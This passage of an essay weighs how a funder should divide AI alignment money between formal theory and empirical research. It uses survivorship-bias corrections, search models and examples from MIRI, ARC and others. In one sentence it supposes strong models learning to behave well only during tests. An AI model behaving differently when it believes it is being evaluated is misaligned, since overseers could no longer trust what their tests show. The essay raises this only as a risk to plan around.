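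So the correction changes the split only if it lowers the estimate for one kind of work more than for the other. A large correction that applied equally to both kinds would still be a reason to spend less on alignment research and more on other ways of reducing the risk.

A moderate mistake in the split doesn't reduce expected value much. If the best share for formal work is 7.7% and she spends 25% on it, the loss is about the same as if her budget were cut by 10%.

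The formula is harder to apply when people have already done a lot of work. In the Pareto model, returns depend on all the work ever done on a problem, so the formula gives the best share of that total, not of next year's budget. Suppose the field has done 10,000 person-years of work, 500 of them formal, and is about to do 600 more. A 7.7% share of the new total is about 815 person-years, so 315 of the next 600, more than half, should be formal. If 1,000 of the earlier person-years had been formal, none of the next 600 should be. Nobody has counted the formal person-years, and much of the older work may have little bearing on present systems. Applying the formula to each year's budget avoids the problem but assumes that past work doesn't matter.

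### Remembered successes in empirical work

The funder's second correction, halving the empirical coefficient, needs as much justification as the first. Optimism about empirical alignment also depends partly on a few well-known successes, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback. People hear much less about training methods abandoned after a month. The conference papers have the same bias, because the three conferences accept only 20–30% of submissions and researchers seldom submit methods that didn't work.

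Some empirical programmes have also ended early. OpenAI announced a Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders left. The team's problem, supervising AI more capable than people, is now a censored case, like most of the problems on MIRI's 2014 agenda.

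Training on human feedback made chatbots more useful and better behaved, but a funder worried about much stronger AI needs methods that will still work on it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), a critique of the whole field, argued that some researchers were developing techniques that might work now but would predictably fail on superhuman systems. If that is right, the empirical record, like the formal one, contains partial successes that look complete.

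Still, the empirical correction should probably be smaller than the formal one. Empirical researchers usually learn within days or weeks that a method has failed, so people in the field have seen many failures, including unpublished ones, whereas almost nobody alive has watched a formalization fail over thirty years. Some empirical studies also report results for every case they attempted, as Chen and colleagues did with ten alignment failures. Halving the estimate for empirical work seems sensible, but that is a guess, and a funder who relies mainly on published papers may need to cut it further.

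### How far apart can tractabilities be?

According to a well-known argument among people who compare charitable causes, the tractability of most problems worth considering lies within a hundredfold range. If so, a correction by a factor of four matters more than it would if some problems were a million times easier than others.

The argument starts with a typical problem, which a doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. If a problem were ten times less tractable, a doubling would have a 1% chance, so people would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, for roughly a 10% chance of solving it. Most solvable problems are probably easier than that. According to the essay that made this argument, a thousandfold increase would give people a much better than 10% chance of solving even a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. If a problem were ten times more tractable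 than the typical one, a doubling would almost certainly solve it, and people rarely find important unsolved problems that easy. These two cases differ in tractability by a factor of 100.

This assumes that returns are logarithmic, that the problem has a solution, and that people have some plan of attack. The essay supported the first assumption partly with the steady rate at which mathematicians prove conjectures, so the usual doubt about precisely stated problems applies. On the third, the mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity "because we do not have an attack". A reader of the essay pointed out that MIRI had described the core of alignment as a problem for which it saw no promising angle of attack.

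The assumption of logarithmic returns can also fail when a solution has a large fixed cost. Commenting on the essay, Cotton-Barratt gave the example of a COVID vaccine. When the disease appeared, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing by itself, because neither amount could pay for distributing a vaccine to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Formal alignment work may have a fixed cost too, since somebody has to turn a theorem into a method that works on the largest models. If so, a small budget spread over many theorists could be worth less than the formula implies.

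Even if all its assumptions hold, the argument does little to narrow the split. If success would be equally valuable in both agendas, formal work's share could range from 1%, if empirical work has a hundredfold advantage, to 99%, if formal work does. The argument is more useful as a check on extreme conclusions. The present 2% share for formal work is best only if the empirical coefficient is about 49 times the formal one. That is possible, but if the whole difference came from tractability, it would be about half the largest gap the argument allows. Someone who thinks the gap is a thousandfold should be able to say which assumption fails, and the most plausible candidate is the lack of a plan of attack.

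### If one success is enough

The formula adds up the value of formal and empirical work, so it assumes that success in one is worth the same whether or not the other succeeds. But they may be substitutes. If success in either would make AI safe by itself, each matters only if the other fails. The funder should then multiply each agenda's coefficient by the chance that the other agenda fails.

Suppose she gives empirical work a 60% chance of success and formal work 5%, the same ratio as the coefficients of 3 and 0.25. The formal coefficient becomes 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, and the empirical one becomes 3 × 0.95 = 2.85. The formal share drops from 7.7% to 3.4%.

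Correcting the empirical estimate now matters more. If she halves both the empirical coefficient and the empirical chance of success, the adjusted coefficients are 0.175 and 1.425, and the formal share more than triples, to 11%. When the values were simply added, the same correction almost doubled the formal share.

These figures take logarithmic returns literally, which becomes a poor approximation when success is already likely. The Pareto model handles high chances better. If the two agendas succeed or fail independently, and z is the work done so far and x the total after the new spending, then

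chance that both fail = (z_formal/x_formal)^α_formal × (z_empirical/x_empirical)^α_empirical

This is smallest when formal work's share is α_formal/(α_formal + α_empirical), which is the original formula. On this model, a funder who started at 7.7% wouldn't need to drop to 3.4%, so substitution may be a weaker reason to cut formal work than it first seems.

The assumption that formal and empirical work would fail independently is a strong one, though. Formal work is most valuable as insurance when its difficulties are unlike those of empirical work, so its value depends on why empirical work would fail. If strong models learned to behave well only during tests, a theorem about what happens inside them might still help. But ARC's programme needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, so it would probably fail too if empirical work failed because nobody could say what good behaviour is.

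OpenAI gave a similar reason for contributing $7.5m to the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for supporting research that would still matter if today's dominant methods didn't scale as expected, and for work that is uncorrelated with the company's own. OpenAI also says it devotes much of its own alignment effort to methods that can scale as models become more capable. A company that depends mainly on its own methods has good reason to fund others in case its own fail, but $7.5m is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

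### If each needs the other

Formal and empirical work may also make each other more useful. For example, theorists could work out what experimenters should measure. In that case, a lower estimate of how productive theorists are can be a reason to hire more of them.

In an extreme case, experimenters can't start a project without a good definition of what they are looking for. Suppose a theorist produces three such definitions a year and an experimenter can test one. A hundred people then complete the most tests, 75 a year, with 25 theorists and 75 experimenters. If correcting for survivorship bias shows that a theorist produces only 0.75 definitions a year, a quarter as many, the old split would leave about 56 experimenters with nothing to test. The best split would then be about 57 theorists and 43 experimenters, who would complete about 43 tests a year. The same correction raises the formal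 share from 25% to 57% here, whereas it cut that share from 25% to 7.7% under the original formula.

Real experimenters depend on theorists less than the extreme case implies, because they have improved models for years with benchmarks they made up themselves. But the example shows that a funder who knows only the size of the correction can't tell which way to move money.

Resolution's founders expect formal and empirical work to complement each other. Their launch announcement gives the example of debate, in which two AIs argue and a judge decides who is right. Game theory might show that honest argument is the best strategy for both AIs. That result would help only if training led the AIs to that strategy, and learning theory might predict whether it would. The founders also think theory makes automated research more reliable, because a false idea then has to survive two different tests.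 If experiments let through 20 of every 100 false ideas, and a theoretical check independently let through a fifth of those, 4 would remain.

Timaeus's founders say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". That may be true if the proof is about the right thing, but they also concede that their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof will benefit from another experiment. Their stronger example is perhaps modest, since their theory might show when in training people can best influence a model, but they would need another method to decide what behaviour to train into it.

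Formal work can probably either replace empirical work or support it, depending on the theory. A complete theory of ideal agents, like the one MIRI wanted, would mostly replace empirical methods if it worked, while a theory of how training shapes a network would mostly help experimenters. A funder should therefore apply a larger survivorship correction to the first kind of work, because a low chance of success there isn't offset by any benefit to experiments.

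### Is formal work neglected?

If returns are logarithmic, the next researcher in a field adds a/x, where x is the number of people already in the field and a is the field's coefficient. For the same a, the next researcher adds more in a smaller field, which is the mathematical case for expanding neglected work. With 13 people in formal work and 591 in everything else, the next formal researcher adds more than the next empirical one as long as the formal coefficient is at least 1/45 of the empirical one.

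When Resolution launched, its founders wrote that "no large theory organizations exist" in alignment, and that safety research at AI companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They doubted that purely empirical approaches could give people good reason for confidence before someone trained a superhuman AI. Another defender of mathematical work argues that it takes little away from empirical research, because language model safety is no longer badly short of money and many mathematicians wouldn't be well suited to that field.

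Supporters also answer the objection that theory takes too long. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that research people can't finish in time may still be useful if AI systems continue it later. A sceptic replied that this assumes the research is going in the right direction, and that if it isn't, handing it to AI systems could entrench bad ideas. The sceptic also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on long-term theory would look for a reason why short timelines don't make it pointless. Both points are fair, but the second applies to anyone who defends their own field and is little evidence of whether the argument is sound.

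The main argument against expanding formal work is that theory hasn't affected real systems. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticised many alignment researchers for doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models" when the field badly needed people working directly on how to align superhuman AI. Resolution itself concedes that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers build the most advanced models. Its founders see this as a reason for a larger organisation with more engineers, but it could equally be evidence that formal work yields little progress.

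Dalrymple's decision at ARIA suggests a different objection, about timing. He is a committed supporter of mathematical guarantees, but he stopped paying for abilities he expected AI models to gain by default. If AI will soon prove theorems cheaply, a funder might do better to wait than to pay mathematicians to prove them now. This is a good argument against paying for proofs, but a much weaker one against paying people to choose definitions, where AI has so far helped least.

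The case for funding neglected work also depends on why it is neglected. A field may be small because few people have considered it, or because many considered it and decided it was hopeless. In the second case, the small number of researchers is evidence of low tractability, and a funder who gives formal work full credit for being neglected without lowering its tractability estimate will spend too much on it. Both explanations seem partly true of formal alignment work. Few people have ever worked on it, but MIRI's leaders, who knew it better than anyone, stopped pursuing it.

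More money may not add many researchers in the short run. Resolution says that experienced people are already a bottleneck, that its own recruiting may worsen the shortage, and that it doesn't currently plan to train people early in their careers. If it mostly hires theorists away from other groups, the formal share of the field's staff will rise by less than you'd expect from the size of the grant.

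Whether a corrected estimate favours expanding formal work depends on the funder's original coefficients for formal and empirical work. If they were 1 and 3 and she divided only the formal one by four, she would want formal work to have 7.7% of the total, well above its 2% share of staff in 2025 and a little above the 6.5% that Resolution's growth might bring. If they were 1 and 10, the same correction would lower her preferred share from 9% to 2.4%, and she would think the field had about the right number of theorists before Resolution hired anyone.

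## How wider uncertainty changes the case for formal work

Suppose a funder can afford a certain amount of formal work and thinks the problem probably needs about ten times as much. She is fairly sure of that figure, so she gives the work almost no chance of success. Then she learns that the historical record behind her figure is incomplete. If she keeps the same best guess but becomes less sure of it, her estimate of the chance of success rises.

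To see why, picture her belief about difficulty as a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the difficulty by ten (a log-normal distribution). She thinks the true difficulty is equally likely to be above or below the median. With a spread, or standard deviation, of 0.5 powers of ten, about two thirds of her belief lies within a factor of 3.2 of the median. With a spread of 1, it lies within a factor of ten. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x, then

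chance of success within budget = Φ(log₁₀(budget / median difficulty) / spread)

Suppose a researcher's median estimate of the effort a problem requires is ten times her budget. If the standard deviation is 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, her budget is two standard deviations below the median, and her chance of success is 2%. Doubling the standard deviation puts her budget only one standard deviation below the median and raises the chance to 16%. The wider distribution contains more very hard cases as well as more easy ones, but she would have failed in the hard cases anyway. If the median is only 0.3 times her budget, she already expects to succeed, so the same doubling mostly adds cases in which she fails, and her chance falls from 85% to 70%.

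A survivorship correction is often one-sided, though, because the missing cases are mostly failures. Suppose she leaves half of her probability where it was and moves the other half to difficulties ten times greater.

| Median difficulty before any correction | Spread of 0.5 | Spread of 1 | Half the belief moved to ten times the difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the budget | 2% | 16% | 1% |
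| Equal to the budget | 50% | 50% | 26% |
| 0.3 of the budget | 85% | 70% | 51% |

One-sided widening lowers the chance of success at every budget, because moving belief towards harder problems never brings more of it within reach.

Formal alignment work probably belongs in the top row, where the correction could take the estimate to 16% or to 1%. Someone who was optimistic because of Turing and Shannon should extend their range towards greater difficulty. A sceptic who relied on hand-picked failures should extend theirs towards easier cases, which may raise their estimate.

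Wider uncertainty can also affect tractability differently from the chance of success. In the bottom row, symmetric widening cuts the chance of success by 15 points, but doubling the budget adds about 10 points whether the spread is 0.5 or 1. In the top row, doubling the budget adds 6 points with the narrow belief and 8 with the wide one.

### Raising the ceiling on difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's cruder model treats every doubling of effort up to a ceiling as equally likely to contain the answer, which makes the effect of one-sided widening easy to calculate. The work that has already failed fixes the lower end of the range, so a less certain forecaster can only raise the upper end. If the ceiling is 100 times the effort already spent, the range contains 6.6 doublings, and the next one has a 15% chance of success. If she raises it to 10,000 times, the range contains 13.3 doublings, and the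 chance falls to 7.5%.

A hundredfold increase in the ceiling therefore only halves the estimate. To get down to 1%, she would need a range of 100 doublings, with a ceiling about 10³⁰ times the effort already spent, which is more than anyone could ever spend. Someone who gives a doubling a 1% chance probably thinks the problem may have no solution, which is a stronger claim than that it is very hard.

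The ceiling is difficult to justify for formal work because nobody knows a slow but reliable way to formalize alignment. By contrast, in the case Cotton-Barratt describes, people already know a slow, repetitive method that requires 100,000 units, and are only unsure whether a quicker one exists.

### Trying the long shot first

Wider uncertainty can also change which work a funder should try first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, considered someone who can investigate several options one at a time, pays for each investigation, and finally keeps only the best reward. Each option has a reservation value, the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between accepting it and paying to investigate. If an option costs c to investigate and pays R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, then

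reservation value = R − c/p

Weitzman proved that a searcher does best by starting with the option that has the highest reservation value and working down the list. She should stop once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every remaining option.

Suppose investigating an option takes effort worth 1. An option with a 10% chance of a reward of 100 has a reservation value of 100 − 1/0.1, or 90, while one with a certain reward of 10 has a reservation value of 9. Both rewards average 10, but a researcher should try the uncertain option first, because she can still take the certain reward if it fails.

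The order makes little difference here. Starting with the long shot gives her 17.1 on average after costs, and starting with the certain option gives 17.0. She would get 9 if she tried just one of them, so nearly all the gain comes from trying both.

A survivorship correction reduces this gain well before it changes the order. If she lowers her estimate of the long shot's chance from 10% to 2.5%, its reservation value is still 60, and it still goes first. But adding it to the certain option is now worth 1.3, down from 8.1.

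Weitzman's example is a research department that wants a cheaper way to make something. The alpha technology costs 15 to develop and saves either 55 or 100, with equal chances. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha looks better by most ordinary standards. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) works through the example without delays and gets reservation values of 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. The department should therefore start with omega, which gives it an average gain of 78, compared with 62.5 from alpha alone.

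### Slow and disputed verdicts

The long shot goes first only because its trial uses few resources and gives a clear result. If the trial used 10 units instead of 1, the long shot's reservation value would drop from 90 to zero.

An unreliable verdict similarly lowers the long shot's reservation value. Suppose every real success passes the trial, but so does a fifth of the failures. The long shot then has a 28% chance of passing, and only 36% of passes are real successes. Its reservation value falls from 90 to 32. If failures passed as often as successes, it would be 9, the same as for the certain option, and the funder would have no reason to prefer the wider gamble.

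Formal alignment work has had slow verdicts, as on most of MIRI's problems of 2014, and disputed ones, as on Solomonoff induction.

A formal trial also seldom delivers the reward itself, but it usually gives the funder a reason to pay for a larger programme. Suppose that programme would cost 20 and be worth 100 if it succeeded. At a 10% chance of success, she shouldn't fund it. But suppose she can first run a trial for 1. Half of the programmes that would succeed pass the trial, and so do 5% of those that would fail. A pass would raise the chance of success to 53%, and she would then fund the programme. The trial is therefore worth 3.1 on average, compared with its cost of 1.

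If a survivorship correction lowers her starting estimate from 10% to 5%, the trial is worth 1.05, barely more than the resources it uses. At 2.5%, it is worth almost nothing. So the correction still matters even when trials use few resources, though someone might conclude otherwise from Weitzman's rule.

Researchers can settle precise conjectures much faster. Under ARC's matching sampling principle, some mechanistic estimator always does at least as well as random sampling, and ARC's researchers had conjectured that one could always do strictly better. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports strict improvements for several kinds of problem, but also that an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the original principle. Weitzman's rule requires clear results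 like this one, but refuting one conjecture provides little evidence about whether ARC's whole plan would make AI safer.

### Paying to keep learning

The grant-maker who in 2017 gave MIRI's theory a 10% chance of helping didn't turn that figure directly into a budget. He advised supporting enough of the work to keep gathering evidence about whether it would apply to advanced AI, and to give other AI researchers a chance to find it and take it up. He also wanted people to be reasonably likely to find out if the theory was more important than it looked. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

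This was sensible advice for someone so uncertain, but it works only if the funded research produces the evidence. He thought his estimate was most likely to rise if someone successfully applied a complete mathematical description of AI to an existing system. Most of the later evidence against the theory came from outside that research, because developers kept building AI by training neural networks, and he would have learned that without funding any theory.

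Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when a funder should keep paying for a project it can stop at any time. The project produces benefits only if it is finished, and each stage reveals more about what the result will be worth.

| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
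| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 200 | −104 |

The last threshold is negative because she would abandon the project before she had to accept a bad result. Her main reason for starting it would be to find out whether the result was unusually good.

These thresholds would favour formal work if its uncertainty were as wide as it seems and were symmetric. They also assume that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman conceded that little is known about how research reduces uncertainty, and formal work can go on for years without reducing it much. The central problem of decision theory, for instance, is still open twelve years after MIRI listed it. A funder should therefore look at how much the last grant changed her estimate, because wide uncertainty is a poor reason to renew a grant that didn't change it.

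Some people in the field think researchers should find out how hard alignment is before trying to solve it. Strong evidence that it was very hard could persuade governments to halt AI development, so a formal programme might be valuable even if it produced only a convincing proof that some approach can't work. The objection is that researchers may learn a lot about the easy parts of alignment and still know almost nothing about the hard ones.

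### Results that should change the formal share

Anyone who funds trials should decide beforehand what would change their mind. The table lists some possible conditions, mostly for ARC's programme, because its goals are concrete enough to test.

| Result | Change to the formal share |
|---|---|
| A theorem predicts an unexpected failure in a working AI model, and experimenters then find it | Large increase |
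| A mechanistic algorithm beats sampling on trained networks with many layers | Increase |
| Someone fully explains a simple but non-trivial case of structure created by training | Small increase |
| Researchers prove more theorems about random networks, with no new use for them | None |
| Two more years of funded attempts produce no such explained case | Cut |
| Someone finds a counterexample to the matching sampling principle itself | Cut for ARC, with little change for other agendas |

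The first result deserves the largest increase because failed programmes rarely had one like it. The second is a natural next step for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which reported progress in 2025 on trained networks with two layers, but deeper networks would be a much better test. For the explained case, an ARC researcher writes that good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag". The two-year limit is a judgement, and a funder could reasonably choose three, though two is already generous given Christiano's view that ARC has a significant chance of learning within a year that it will fail.

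ARC's most neglected problem, defining good behaviour mathematically, isn't in the table because nobody could check the result soon. The same researcher expects it will be years before ARC can test its techniques for this problem. A funder who considers only testable results may therefore fund the parts of formal work that needed help least. She should probably set aside some money for definitions and ask outside critics to look for absurd consequences in them. Such criticism costs little and has exposed loopholes before.

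The share given to formal work should also depend on how well empirical methods are working. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, developers will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, and tools that inspect a model's internal activity will become more valuable. Some of those tools could come from theory, but Lindsey's team is building them mainly by experiment, so the trend alone justifies only a small increase in formal work.

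Funders could reduce survivorship bias for later forecasters by publishing these conditions before the work starts and reporting every outcome. Britain's Alignment Project has already chosen its first 60 projects, without knowing which would succeed. If somebody records in five years which ones met their original goals, forecasters will have a better reference class for the tractability of formal work than Turing, Kolmogorov, Shannon and Pearl.

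### A deadline set by AI progress

Learning is useful only if the funder can still act on it. In Weitzman's original version of the example with two technologies, alpha takes one period to develop, omega takes two, and money loses value at 10% a period. These delays reduce the value of adding omega to alpha from 15.5 to 0.8.

Weitzman mentions that the discount rate can also represent the chance that a catastrophe ends the search with nothing. If a period is a year, his 10% rate corresponds to a yearly chance of about 9%. Someone who thinks AI progress is at least that likely to make alignment research useless in any given year should therefore be very reluctant to delay other work to wait for a theory.

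But she doesn't have to delay it. Much of the loss in the example comes from the department collecting nothing until it has stopped searching. Suppose it developed both technologies at once, used alpha after a year, and switched to omega a year later if omega worked. Omega would then add about 7. Alignment funders are in a similar position, since developers can use today's empirical methods while theorists keep working. A deadline is therefore a strong argument against putting formal work first, but a weaker one against doing some of it alongside empirical work.

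The risk of running out of time still limits how long a trial can take. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that time runs out. The earlier trial, which cost 1 and was worth 3.1, is then worth 1.6 if it and the programme after it take three years together. If they take five years, the trial is worth barely more than it cost, and if they take six, it is worth less. A two-year trial would therefore leave only three years for the programme.

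Interpretability researchers at two AI companies have already moved towards work with quicker results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems where experiments could measure progress. Lindsey's team made a similar move, mostly to meet present needs, such as investigating why models misbehave, and not because of a predicted date for advanced AI. Still, a ten-year formal programme would struggle to get support from anyone who plans only 18 months ahead.

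AI progress also helps settle some conjectures faster, as the counterexample to ARC's stronger conjecture shows. A deadline is therefore a weaker objection to formal projects that can state a conjecture early than to those still looking for the right definition.

Deadlines can also make Weitzman's order wrong. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options, each with a 1% chance of paying 100. One pays 1 if it fails and is available only in the first round. The other pays nothing if it fails, but it is slightly cheaper to investigate and stays available for longer. Weitzman's rule puts the cheaper option first because its reservation value is higher (1.01 compared with 1), so the other option expires before the searcher can investigate it. She gains about 0.01 on average, when she could have gained 1 by starting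 with the option that expires.

If a funder stops all formal work until the evidence improves, the researchers she could have funded may have taken other jobs by then. MIRI ended its Agent Foundations team in 2024, and experienced alignment theorists are already scarce. Keeping a small team costs money every year, but it may be the only way to expand quickly if one of the results in the table appears.
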